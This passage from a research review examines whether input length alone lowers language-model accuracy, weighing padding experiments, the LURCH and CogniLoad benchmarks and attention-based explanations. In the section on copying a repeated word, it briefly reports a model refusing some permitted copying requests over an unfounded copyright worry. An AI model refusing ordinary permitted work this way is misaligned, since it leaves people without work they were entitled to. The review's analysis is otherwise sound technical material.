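In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues ran a more thorough series of tests. They used four kinds of short problem: multiple-choice exam questions, school mathematics problems, small programming tasks, and sums of three variables chosen from a list of 50. They split each problem into evidence and a question. The evidence went in one block at the start of the input, where models usually find things most easily, and the question went at the end, with padding between them.

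In a separate run, the researchers checked whether the model could still find the evidence by asking it to recite the evidence and the question word for word, counting any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, as many as without padding. But its accuracy on those questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%.

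"Perfect retrieval" slightly overstates this result. The model could retrieve the text when told to recite it, but it may not have done so when it answered. On the exam questions, it had to name an option without reciting or reasoning first. Banerjee and colleagues likewise found that models asked only for an answer reported fewer needles than they could locate. On the variable sums at 30,000 tokens, Llama recited only 83% of the problems exactly, so retrieval failures may account for part of that loss.

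Du and colleagues then replaced the essays used as padding with blank space, which contains almost nothing to distract a model. In another test they masked the padding, so that the model could not attend to it but still treated the question as 30,000 positions away from the evidence. Finally, they moved the blank space to the start of the input and put the evidence directly before the question.

| Padding of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B | Variable sums | Mathematics | Exam questions | Programming |
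|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Blank space between them | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Masked tokens between them | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Blank space before both | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points from the score without padding. On the variable sums, replacing the essays with blank space recovered 37 of the 85 lost points, and moving the evidence next to the question recovered another 28. On the exam questions, the two changes together recovered fewer than 5 of 24 points. The padding's content and the distance between evidence and question therefore explain about three quarters of the loss on the variable sums but only a fifth on the exam questions.

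The remaining losses contradict the strong version of the thesis for this model, because blank space adds no distractors, facts or reasoning steps. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find x3 given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model repeated every condition and worked out that x2 is 100, but then answered that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

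Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be noise. For example, when blank space came before the evidence, the other open model, Mistral-7B, gained 3 points on the variable sums at 18,750 tokens and lost 17 at 30,000. But the overall direction was the same for both open models on all four tasks.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

Three commercial models took the test with blank space between evidence and question.

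| Padding of 30,000 tokens | Variable sums | Mathematics | Exam questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | −4.8 | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

The Claude results are unreliable. The rows for variable sums and programming match exactly at every length, including the starting score of 90.2%, which suggests a copying error. The model is also named as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper's text but Claude 3.5 in its table. On the exam questions, Claude's score fell to 14.6%. A model that had only lost track of the problem would still get about 25% by guessing, so Claude was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

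Apart from Claude, the commercial models show little of the effect. GPT-4o lost an average of 2.8 points over the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 did about as well as without padding. Both still solved every variable sum, whereas Llama lost half of its score on that task. The phrase "substantial and mostly consistent", which Du and colleagues use for the degradation in the commercial models, fits their two open models much better.

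### Reciting the evidence before answering

If a model can recite evidence that it fails to use, it should do better when given the recited text instead of the original input. Du and colleagues tested this with two separate requests. The first asked the model to copy out the relevant evidence, and the second gave it only that copy and the question.

On mathematics problems padded with essays, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% at 26,250 tokens. Part of this gain was unrelated to length, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding. On RULER's two question-answering tasks, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points, and at 128,000 tokens it gained 2.2 points on one task and nothing on the other.

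These gains show that the padding interfered with using the evidence rather than with finding it. They cannot show how much of the interference came from length, because the second request removes the essays' content along with their tokens. The method also depends on accurate recitation, because if the model leaves out a necessary fact in the first step, it cannot recover that fact in the second.

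### Copying a repeated word

Hong and colleagues used text with even less information than an ordinary padded problem. They repeated a word up to 10,000 times, inserted one different word, such as "apples" among thousands of copies of "apple", and asked models to reproduce the text exactly. The two words, the number of repetitions and the position of the odd word describe the whole input in fewer than 100 bits.

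Every model family did worse as the sequence grew. The models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came early, and some kept writing the common word until they reached their output limit. Gemini models began producing words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words. Given 5,000 words that were nearly all "golden", Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the requests, in some cases citing a risk of reproducing copyrighted text. The researchers left such refusals out of the scores.

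However, a longer input in this task also requires a longer output, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. At a constant error rate of 1 in 10,000 words, it would copy 25 words correctly 99.8% of the time but 10,000 words only 37% of the time. Repetition also makes the task harder, because the model has to keep count of identical words, whereas in ordinary prose each sentence helps it keep its place. The experiment is good evidence that models can fail on text with almost no information, but weak evidence that reading a long input caused the failure.

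### Documents at their natural length

Padding of any kind makes an input artificial, so *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* uses documents at their natural length. Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 questions about short Wikipedia passages and 500 about whole stories. Its score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, held steady until the input filled about 40% of the 131,072-token window. By 50%, the score had fallen by almost half, and it did not recover on longer inputs.

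No question in this experiment appears at two lengths, so comparing the short inputs with the long ones means comparing encyclopedia passages with stories. The sharp fall occurs among the stories, so the switch from passages to stories cannot explain it. But longer stories usually contain more information, and they may be a different kind of text, since novels tend to be longer than film scripts. Asking the same question about one chapter and then about the whole book would have been a better test of length, although that would still add information as well as tokens.

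The paper also describes its short inputs inconsistently. It gives their average length as about 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the context window, but also lists them as 5% to 10% of the window.

Another experiment with natural documents gave a different result. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, has 405 tasks based on everyday records such as group chats, personal notes and fitness logs. The records range from 5,400 to 170,800 tokens. Several models did worse on longer records when they answered without reasoning first, but showed no consistent decline when they reasoned. GPT-5.4 solved 23.1% of the tasks above 32,000 tokens, compared with 19.3% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse at medium lengths but recovered on the longest.

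This result is no better evidence that length is harmless. None of the chats or notes exceeds 35,000 tokens, so nearly all the inputs above 32,000 must be logs of behaviour and activity. These include records of games, on which GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the tasks. If the longest records happen to come with easier questions, those questions could hide a real loss from length. Natural documents make a test more realistic, but they don't strengthen the evidence about causes, because the outcome depends on which documents happen to be long.

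### Padding unlike the training text

Training data rarely contains 30,000 consecutive spaces, so the performance losses that Du and colleagues measured might come from the unusual padding rather than the number of tokens.

Liu found strong evidence that this objection applies to masking. In a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96–99% when neutral padding was visible to the model and 48–54% when the same padding was masked. Hiding irrelevant text should, if anything, make retrieval easier, so the masking itself must do harm. Liu attributes the harm to the long gap in positions, which doesn't occur in training. The masked results are therefore the least useful, even though they look like the purest test of length.

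Padding with blank space can also give misleading results. In Liu's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of exam questions correctly without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and only 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. The blank space lowered accuracy much more than the neutral text did, even though it contained less information. At 2,048 tokens, the blank space had no such effect.

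The objection does not apply to the essays, which are ordinary prose. On every task, they lowered Llama's scores more than blank space did. A defender of the strong version could reply that the essays added distinct information. No choice of padding avoids both objections, because text with almost no information has to repeat itself, which makes it unusual. But the strong version makes no exception for unusual text, so the losses that blank space caused in several small models are still evidence against it.

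### Padding tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Some well-known weaknesses of that generation have faded, including trouble with facts in the middle of long inputs, which Queen and Zou retested. Today's leading models also reason at length before they answer, and can repeat the evidence as they do so.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five such reasoning models by putting 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions.

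| Model | Mathematics, no padding | Mathematics, 64K padding | Science, no padding | Science, 64K padding | Change in reasoning tokens, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% | −14% |
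| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | −21% |

All five models did worse on the mathematics problems, and four did worse on the science questions. Gemini's loss in mathematics was only ten problems out of 400 and could be chance, but gpt-oss-120b lost almost 10 points in mathematics and over 20 in science. The models did not seem to mistake the plays for part of the problem. When Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned them, it dismissed them as irrelevant.

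The models checked their work less when padding was added. With padding, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly earlier than without it, but then stopped much sooner. In a further test, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was nearly complete, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without padding and 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the padding must have caused the difference.

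The subject of the padding made almost no difference to scores. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% instead of 64.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% instead of 67.8%. This counts against the idea that long inputs lower scores only when they contain text resembling the problem.

Token count is not the whole explanation either. In four of the five models, adding one unrelated question and its answer earlier in the context shortened the reasoning on science questions more than adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did, although such an exchange is probably far shorter. Some of the effect may come from having any other text in the context, regardless of its length.

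Unfamiliarity with padded inputs may explain the shorter reasoning better than it explains the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on problems preceded by up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model then reasoned for almost as long with 32,000 tokens of padding as with none, but the padding still lowered its accuracy on an easier set of mathematics problems from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before this training, the same padding had lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%. The training evidently led the model to check its work again, but the checks were still less effective than in a short context.

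At much greater lengths, *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of linked items in inputs that also contain unrelated text, such as essays or code. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since even an 11-point fall could be chance. The shortest input was 200,000 tokens long, so the comparison would miss any harm that occurs before that point. The strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than any model in these padding tests.

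### Which version survives

The strong version fails as a general claim, though it may still hold for particular models and tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added variables perfectly across 30,000 tokens of blank space, and the model that Liu tested on retrieval found a hidden code in neutral text of about the same length. Both tasks were simple. On harder problems, padding usually reduced performance, even in models from 2026.

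The moderate version fits these results better. When tens of thousands of tokens of padding were added to a fixed problem, most of the stronger models lost less than 10 points, and some lost nothing. Changing the question while keeping the length constant can lower scores much more. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lost 74 points this way on Jain and Velingker's lists of strings. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and nobody matched the amount of padding to the change in difficulty.

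Length and load also seem to make each other's effects worse. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each, with and without the added Shakespeare, performance fell mainly on the problems that the models already found moderately or very difficult. How much an extra 64,000 tokens hurts performance therefore depends on what the model has to do with the rest of the input.

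## Length and the other factors in one analysis

Two studies measured length and other factors in the same models, so they don't rely on a rough comparison between padding experiments and fixed-length ones. Qin and colleagues found that length mattered about as much as the share of the text needed to answer a question and the number of steps required. In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) called length "a dominant constraint", but their longer inputs also required more reasoning.

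### LURCH: questions about real documents

Qin and colleagues built their benchmark, LURCH, by filtering 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources down to 6,550 from 17. They dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text. The remaining questions cover material such as financial reports, scientific articles, novels and chat histories. Every input has between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, with a median of 103,000. The evidence for a typical question makes up 0.66% of the input, and 65% of the questions take at least two dependent steps.

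Four models answered every question three times: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Their average score was about 85%. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the score changes with one factor when the others stay the same. If p is the expected score and L the number of tokens, the equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = source + model + a·log L + b·log(scope) + c·log(dispersion) + d·log(depth)

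The source and model terms account for differences in benchmark difficulty and model ability. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. To express the results in percentage points, Qin and colleagues compared predicted scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each factor within each source.

| Factor | Change in score, all 17 sources (95% interval) | Change in score, nine sources where depth varies (95% interval) |
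|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 (−3.07 to −1.20) | −2.72 (−3.90 to −1.54) |
| Length | −1.66 (−2.49 to −0.83) | −2.12 (−3.19 to −1.06) |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 (−2.35 to −0.85) | −3.02 (−4.44 to −1.61) |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 (−1.84 to −0.36) | −0.77 (−1.28 to −0.25) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the factors with confidence. The first column also understates the effect of depth, because eight sources have the same depth at the 25th and 75th percentiles and so count as showing no change. In the other nine, depth has the largest estimated effect.

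Length hurt more when the evidence was spread out. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered the score by 1.13 points when dispersion was low and by 2.01 points when it was high. The paper's abstract describes performance that "degrades sharply" on dispersed evidence and stays "relatively stable" on localised evidence. The measured contrast is much smaller than this wording suggests. The two drops differ by 0.88 points on an average score of 85%, and the drop at low dispersion is more than half the drop at high dispersion.

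The small effects do not prove that length is harmless, because length varies little within each source. Only 34% of the questions have inputs that could double in length and stay within the range found in their source, compared with 91% for a doubling of scope. LURCH also has no inputs shorter than 32,000 tokens. Most of the padding experiments used inputs around or below that length, so any loss that occurs by then already affects every LURCH score.

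Length, scope, dispersion and depth don't predict individual scores well. Together they reduced the prediction error by 0.7%, while knowing only which source a question came from reduced it by 4.5%. With source and model in the equation, adding length brought the total reduction from 5.77% to 5.83%, and adding the other three factors brought it to 6.38%. The other three therefore improved the predictions more than length did, but the equation still leaves out most of what makes one question harder than another, including the number of distractors and the amount of distinct information. LURCH shows that inferential load matters but provides almost no evidence about information density.

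### How far to trust the estimates

LURCH is observational, so, as in other tests on natural documents, the longer documents may also differ in other ways. A longer financial report, for example, probably comes from a more complicated company and has more figures that resemble the correct one.

Length is also much easier to measure than the other factors. The AI model that drew the reasoning graphs was given the correct answer beforehand. When it and the second model disagreed on depth, they usually differed by one step, but the rank correlation between their depths was only 0.48. For sources without marked evidence, another AI model picked out anything potentially useful, and the researchers widened each passage to its whole paragraph or table, so the measured scope may be larger than the question requires. Random errors in measuring a factor usually make its estimated effect smaller, so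 depth and scope may matter more, relative to length, than the table suggests.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether the selected evidence was sufficient by having Gemini 3.7 Flash answer each question from the evidence alone. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly all three times. This filter also removes questions that are hard even in a short input, which probably narrows the range of reasoning difficulty.

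Some models differed from the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher when scope was larger. When scope was low, it also scored 1.21 points higher on longer inputs. Perhaps Gemini finds evidence more easily when the evidence fills more of the input, which would fit Bianchi and colleagues' results with longer needles. But it is hard to see why more text would help a model find a small amount of evidence, so the longer documents may have had easier questions.

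Difficulties also add up across factors. The 164 questions that were above their source's median on scope, dispersion and depth, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below average. Questions that were extreme on one factor and not above the median on the others scored 2.8 points below. The uncertainty is large (the interval for the 164 questions runs from −9.6 to −1.3), and Qin and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Questions with both high dispersion and high depth scored lowest, at 8.0 points below average, but 62% of them came from SciTrek, a benchmark on counting and comparing facts across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, the gap between deep and shallow questions on dispersed evidence shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8.

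### Longer inputs with more evidence

The length effect in LURCH is not the effect of padding, because padding adds no evidence and so lowers the scope. Scope is S / L, where S is the number of evidence tokens, so an input can get longer at a constant scope only if it also gains evidence. At a scope of 1%, for example, an input of 100,000 tokens has 1,000 tokens of evidence and one of 200,000 has 2,000.

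The effect of padding can be worked out from the same equation. Since log(S / L) = log S − log L, the terms for length and scope can be rearranged:

a·log L + b·log(S / L) = (a − b)·log L + b·log S

If S stays fixed while L grows, the relevant coefficient is a − b. For the four models together, a and b are both negative, so a − b is less negative than a and could even be positive. Padding should therefore do less harm than one would predict from the length coefficient alone.

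The share of the length effect that remains for padding depends on the units. The paper gives coefficients of −0.11 for length and −0.21 for scope, each per standard deviation. Scope varies more than a thousandfold in LURCH and length at most eightfold, so a standard deviation of scope covers many more doublings. If, for illustration, one standard deviation were 0.6 doublings of length and 2.5 doublings of scope, each doubling would change the log-odds by about −0.18 for length and −0.08 for scope. That would leave −0.10 for padding, a little over half of the length effect.

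This calculation assumes that the padding is spread evenly through the input, which keeps dispersion about the same. If all the padding goes before the first piece of evidence or after the last, doubling the length also roughly halves the dispersion, and the coefficient becomes approximately a − b − c. Since c is also negative, padding at the ends should do even less harm than evenly spread padding. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, b is positive, so the correction for scope has the opposite sign and padding should hurt the model more than its length coefficient suggests.

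An appendix to the paper replaces scope with the number of evidence tokens. In the basic equation, this only rearranges the terms and leaves the predictions unchanged. It makes a real difference when the researchers test whether length does more harm at high scope, because the test multiplies the two factors together:

log L × log(S / L) = log L × log S − (log L)²

Because of the squared term, a length effect that gets stronger in longer inputs could look like an interaction with scope. Using S instead removes that term, and length still did more harm when there was more evidence to use. With S held fixed, the extra tokens are all text that the question doesn't need, so this version is closer to a test of padding. But it still compares different documents, and the extra text is real prose with its own facts and distractors.

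### CogniLoad: puzzles with separate settings

Kaiser and colleagues avoided the problems of real documents by generating logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a series of statements that change facts about several people, such as where they are or what colour hat they have on, followed by a question about one person's final state. The researchers could set three things independently:

- difficulty, from 1 to 10, which increases the number of people, attributes and clauses that interact
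- length, from 20 to 250 statements
- the "needle-to-hay ratio", from 5% to 95%, which is the share of statements that matter for the person in the question

They tested 22 reasoning models from 2025 or earlier on all 140 combinations, with up to 14,000 puzzles per model.

| Model | 20 statements | 50 | 100 | 250 | Ran out of tokens at 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 9% |
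| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | 0% |

Only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at 250 statements. But length in CogniLoad is the number of statements, and each one is another change that the model has to apply or rule out, so it is largely a measure of inferential load. By the definitions used for LURCH, longer puzzles have more evidence and usually more steps. No version of the puzzle adds text without adding statements, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of padding. The inputs are also short by current standards, since each puzzle and the model's response had to fit into 32,768 tokens, about the length at which LURCH begins.

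The size of the length effect also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. Qwen3-32B lost 56 points between 20 and 250 statements and 48 between the lowest and highest difficulty. GPT-5 lost 24 and 18 points over the same ranges. A narrower range of lengths or a wider range of difficulty might have made difficulty the larger effect for both models.

Accumulated mistakes explain part of the decline. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate per statement, its 96% accuracy at 100 statements would fall to about 91% at 250. Its accuracy at 250 was about 84% on the puzzles it finished. For o3, the same calculation gives 85%, but the real figure was 73%. A mix of easy and hard puzzles cannot explain the gap. The hard puzzles would fail early, so accuracy should then fall more slowly than it would with a constant error rate. The models therefore seem more likely to make an error on each statement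 as the puzzle grows. The cause could be the longer input, the model's own longer reasoning, or a more tangled set of facts to track.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 21% on puzzles with 250 statements, but in 268 of those 350 puzzles it used up the 32,768 tokens before it could answer, which Kaiser and colleagues attribute to verbosity. It got 72 of the remaining 82 right, or 88%. The puzzles it finished were probably easier than average, but the 21% score clearly reflects the token limit more than the model's ability to follow 250 statements. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B rarely hit the limit, and most of their errors were wrong final values.

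### Distractors and relevant statements

The share of relevant statements had a less obvious effect. Many models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. GPT-5, for example, scored 97% at the lowest share, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 61% and then recovered to 64%. Other models did not recover, including Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which fell from 59% to 45%.

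Kaiser and colleagues attribute the U-shape to two competing effects. With the number of statements fixed, a higher ratio replaces distractors with relevant changes, so the model has less to ignore but more to follow. A puzzle of 100 statements has 5 relevant statements and 95 distractors at the lowest setting, and 95 relevant statements and 5 distractors at the highest. The hardest puzzles have many of both.

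The U-shape means that broader evidence does not always make a task harder. Broader evidence went with lower scores in LURCH, but typical scope there is below 1%, while CogniLoad starts at 5%. The number of relevant changes also cannot be the only source of difficulty, because a puzzle with 19 times as many was sometimes no harder. Models probably have to do some work on every statement, even the irrelevant ones.

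Difficulty and length made each other's effects worse in 17 of the 22 models. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interaction, which Kaiser and colleagues consider consistent with the models handling the two demands almost separately. But an interaction would have been harder to detect in these two models, because they got only about 1,400 puzzles each, a tenth as many as most of the open models, and made few mistakes on the shorter ones.

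### An experiment that would separate the factors

Qin and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the surrounding text while the evidence and the reasoning stay fixed. To compare several causes at once, a tester would need a factorial experiment, which covers every combination of their settings. One possible design has four factors with three settings each:

| Factor | Possible settings | How to keep it separate |
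|---|---|---|
| Length | 16K, 64K and 256K tokens | Repeat the same block of ordinary prose until the input is long enough |
| Distinct information | Blocks of 500, 3,000 and 12,000 tokens | Change the size of the block and keep the total length |
| Distractors | 0, 10 and 100 statements | Fix their number, so that longer inputs do not get more |
| Dependent steps | 1, 4 and 16 | Use the same questions, with the same evidence, at every length |

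Repeating a block separates length from information, because a 12,000-token block holds the same facts whether it appears once or 21 times. But heavily repeated text is unusual, like the blank space that Du and colleagues used, so the tester would also want to try another kind of padding. The tester should randomize the positions of the evidence and distractors, set the output limit high enough for the model to finish, and report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

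Researchers have already built several of the parts needed to study length and the other factors together. *Verbose ListOps (VLO)* (2025) responds to benchmarks that fail to separate length from reasoning complexity by turning nested list calculations into long, coherent stories. DeepMind's Michelangelo benchmark has a method for increasing complexity and length independently, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Michelangelo benchmark reveals limitations of long context LLMs*. Yang and colleagues use invented biographies that let a tester set the number of distractors. Jain and Velingker vary the question, the distractors and the number of items to search, but mostly one at a time and at a single target length for their artificial lists, so their results cannot show how these factors combine with length.

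If the strong version of the density thesis were true, accuracy would be the same at all three lengths for every combination of the other factors. Under the moderate version, a factor's apparent importance depends on the range tested, so the tester could instead report what change in one factor has the same effect as a given change in another. If one more step lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 and each doubling of the length lowered them by 0.1, one more step would have the same effect as five doublings, which make the input 32 times as long. This ratio would still be specific to a model and a type of task, but it would not depend on the range tested.

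The experiment would have to be large to detect effects as small as those in LURCH. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 83%, a tester needs about 5,000 independent answers at each of the two lengths. A factorial design makes this manageable, because every answer counts toward the estimates for all four factors. With 81 combinations, a tester would need about 185 answers for each, or about 15,000 in total for one model. Comparing the same question across conditions should reduce that number. Testing whether length lowers accuracy more when a question takes more steps would require about four times as many answers for an effect of the same size.

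## Why attention might fail on long or dense inputs

Most experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers have proposed three main explanations of what goes wrong in between. Tokens may compete for a fixed amount of attention, too little information may pass from one part of the input to another, or training may give models too little practice with long distances. These explanations imply different effects of length and density, so evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

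### Competition for attention

Each layer of a model has many attention heads, units that each compare tokens in their own way. A head gives every earlier token a score, which is higher if the token seems more relevant. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Adding one point to a token's score multiplies its weight before normalization by e, or about 2.718. No score gives a weight of exactly zero, so every added token slightly reduces the weights of the others.

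Suppose the token that holds the answer has an attention score of 10, and the other 11,999 tokens in the input are filler with a score of 0. Softmax exponentiates each score, so the answer token contributes e^10, or about 22,026, to the total, and each filler token contributes 1. The answer token's attention weight is 22,026 / (22,026 + 11,999), or 65%. In an input of a million tokens, its weight would be 2%.

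Replacing ten of the 12,000 tokens with distractors that score 8 cuts the target's weight from 65% to 35%, because each distractor contributes e^8, or about 2,981. It would take about 29,800 extra filler tokens to lower the weight as much.

| Input length | Target's weight, no distractors | Target's weight, ten distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 42% |
| 12,000 tokens | 65% | 35% |
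| 30,000 tokens | 42% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Length and distractors therefore both add to the same sum. If a model needed a weight of about 35% to answer correctly, it could do so with ten distractors in a short input or with 30,000 tokens of filler, but not with both. This may be why Hong and colleagues found that distractors did more damage in longer haystacks. At a million tokens, the distractors hardly matter in this example because the filler already gets nearly all the weight.

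The formula has no term for the amount of distinct information in the input. Ten copies of one distractor do as much harm as ten different distractors with the same scores, and an essay does no more harm than a repeated sentence of the same length if the head scores both at 0. Competition can therefore explain why distractors hurt, but not why distinct information would hurt by itself. It also fits Bianchi and colleagues' finding that longer needles are easier to find. If ten evidence tokens each score 10, instead of only one token doing so, together they get 95% of the weight in the 12,000-token input.

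### Must attention spread out?

To keep 65% of the attention among a million tokens, the target would need a score of 14.4 instead of 10. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that to guarantee the target a fixed weight, its lead over the other tokens must grow with the logarithm of the input length. Each time the length doubles, the lead must grow by about 0.7 points. This increase is modest, so the important question is whether trained models can achieve it.

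*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in standard models with a finite vocabulary, heads that attend to the entire input cannot stay focused on a few tokens indefinitely as the input grows. The attention scores in these heads stay within a fixed range, so each token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

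Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The larger sets also made the task harder, because the gap between the largest item and the next largest tends to shrink as the number of items grows.

The proof does not establish that attention spreads too thin within the windows people use. Whether it does depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, which Veličković and colleagues measured in Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was 5.69, which would let a head give one token at most 2.4% of the weight among 12,000. The largest was 14.78, which would allow up to 72% among a million. Most heads therefore could not single out a token in a long input, but a few might, and retrieval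 seems to need only a few. *The First Drop of Ink* puts the share of heads responsible for retrieval at about 1% to 2%.

### Weights measured in real models

*The First Drop of Ink* also measured how strongly such heads in Llama-3.1-8B responded to different kinds of text. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence but only 2 to 3 points above related passages that lacked the answer. On average, a token from a related passage received about 340 times as much weight as a token of filler. A single related passage of 120 tokens would then receive as much weight as about 41,000 tokens of filler.

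If competition for attention causes the errors, the first few distractors should reduce performance the most, because later ones also take attention weight from other distractors. This was tested at 128,000 tokens by gradually replacing filler with related passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, on questions people typed into Google, the first 10% of replacements caused 58% of the total performance loss.

Liu compared the attention weight on the evidence with the model's success in each of 126,473 trials on five small models. The weight accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text lowered the probability of the right answer, while the logarithm of input length accounted for 2% to 8%. Those inputs ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much length could matter, but attention weight was also the better predictor in two models tested at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.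 Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until the weight on the evidence dropped to about 35%, then fell steeply. Liu did not test whether changing the attention weights changed the answers, so the results show only that low weight is correlated with failure.

A filtering experiment in *The First Drop of Ink* is harder to reconcile with competition. One set of inputs began with about 102,000 tokens of related passages and 26,000 of random Wikipedia passages, and the researchers removed only related text. The other set began with the proportions reversed, and they removed only random text. When both had shrunk to 47,000 tokens, the first had lost about four fifths of its related text and the second had lost none. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both, though the first should have improved much more if related text takes most of the attention weight. Removing related text worked better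 than removing random text only when almost no related text was left. Random passages may compete more strongly than the repeated filler did, or a shorter input may help for reasons other than competition.

### Attempts to sharpen attention

If weak attention to the evidence causes failures, concentrating the attention weights should help. The simplest way is to divide all the attention scores by a temperature, a number that widens the gaps between them when it is below 1. A temperature of 0.9 would raise the target's weight in the 12,000-token example with ten distractors from 35% to 44%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same change lowered accuracy at every proportion of distractors. The model was trained with a temperature of 1, so the change may have disrupted other things that attention does.

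Veličković and colleagues instead adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the attention weights were. This raised the small network's accuracy at finding the largest of 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. When they trained Gemma 2B with the adjustment, it did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, which suggests that models can use sharper attention if they are trained with it.

Bansal and colleagues have the model read each document once, then train it briefly on random short stretches of the text. The training changes only the query weights, which help determine which earlier tokens each token attends to, and leaves the stored representation of the document unchanged. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on tasks from one long-document benchmark and 14.1 on tasks from another. The document and its length stayed the same, so the model must have been failing to use information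 it already had. The gains fit the competition account, but training on a document could also help in other ways, such as by making its subject more familiar.

### A limit on how much information gets through

A model can locate every relevant token and still fail if the answer depends on too many of them. Schnabel and colleagues study this with a simplified model of attention called the bounded attention prefix oracle. The input is cut in two at an arbitrary point, and the second part has to produce the answer with limited help from the first:

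- a summary of at most a bits, prepared without seeing the second part
- at most b individual tokens, chosen with the second part in view

The summary has to be prepared in advance because language models attend only to earlier tokens. A problem is easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any size, wherever the input is cut, and hard if the values must grow with the size of the input.

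Looking up one customer's balance is easy because the second part can retrieve the one record it needs. Deciding whether most balances exceed 500,000 is hard because the summary has to carry a running count, and looking at a few individual records does not help. The count takes about 10 bits for 600 records and 20 bits for a million. Determining whether any route connects two points in a network is also hard, because a summary prepared before the two points are known would have to cover almost every pair.

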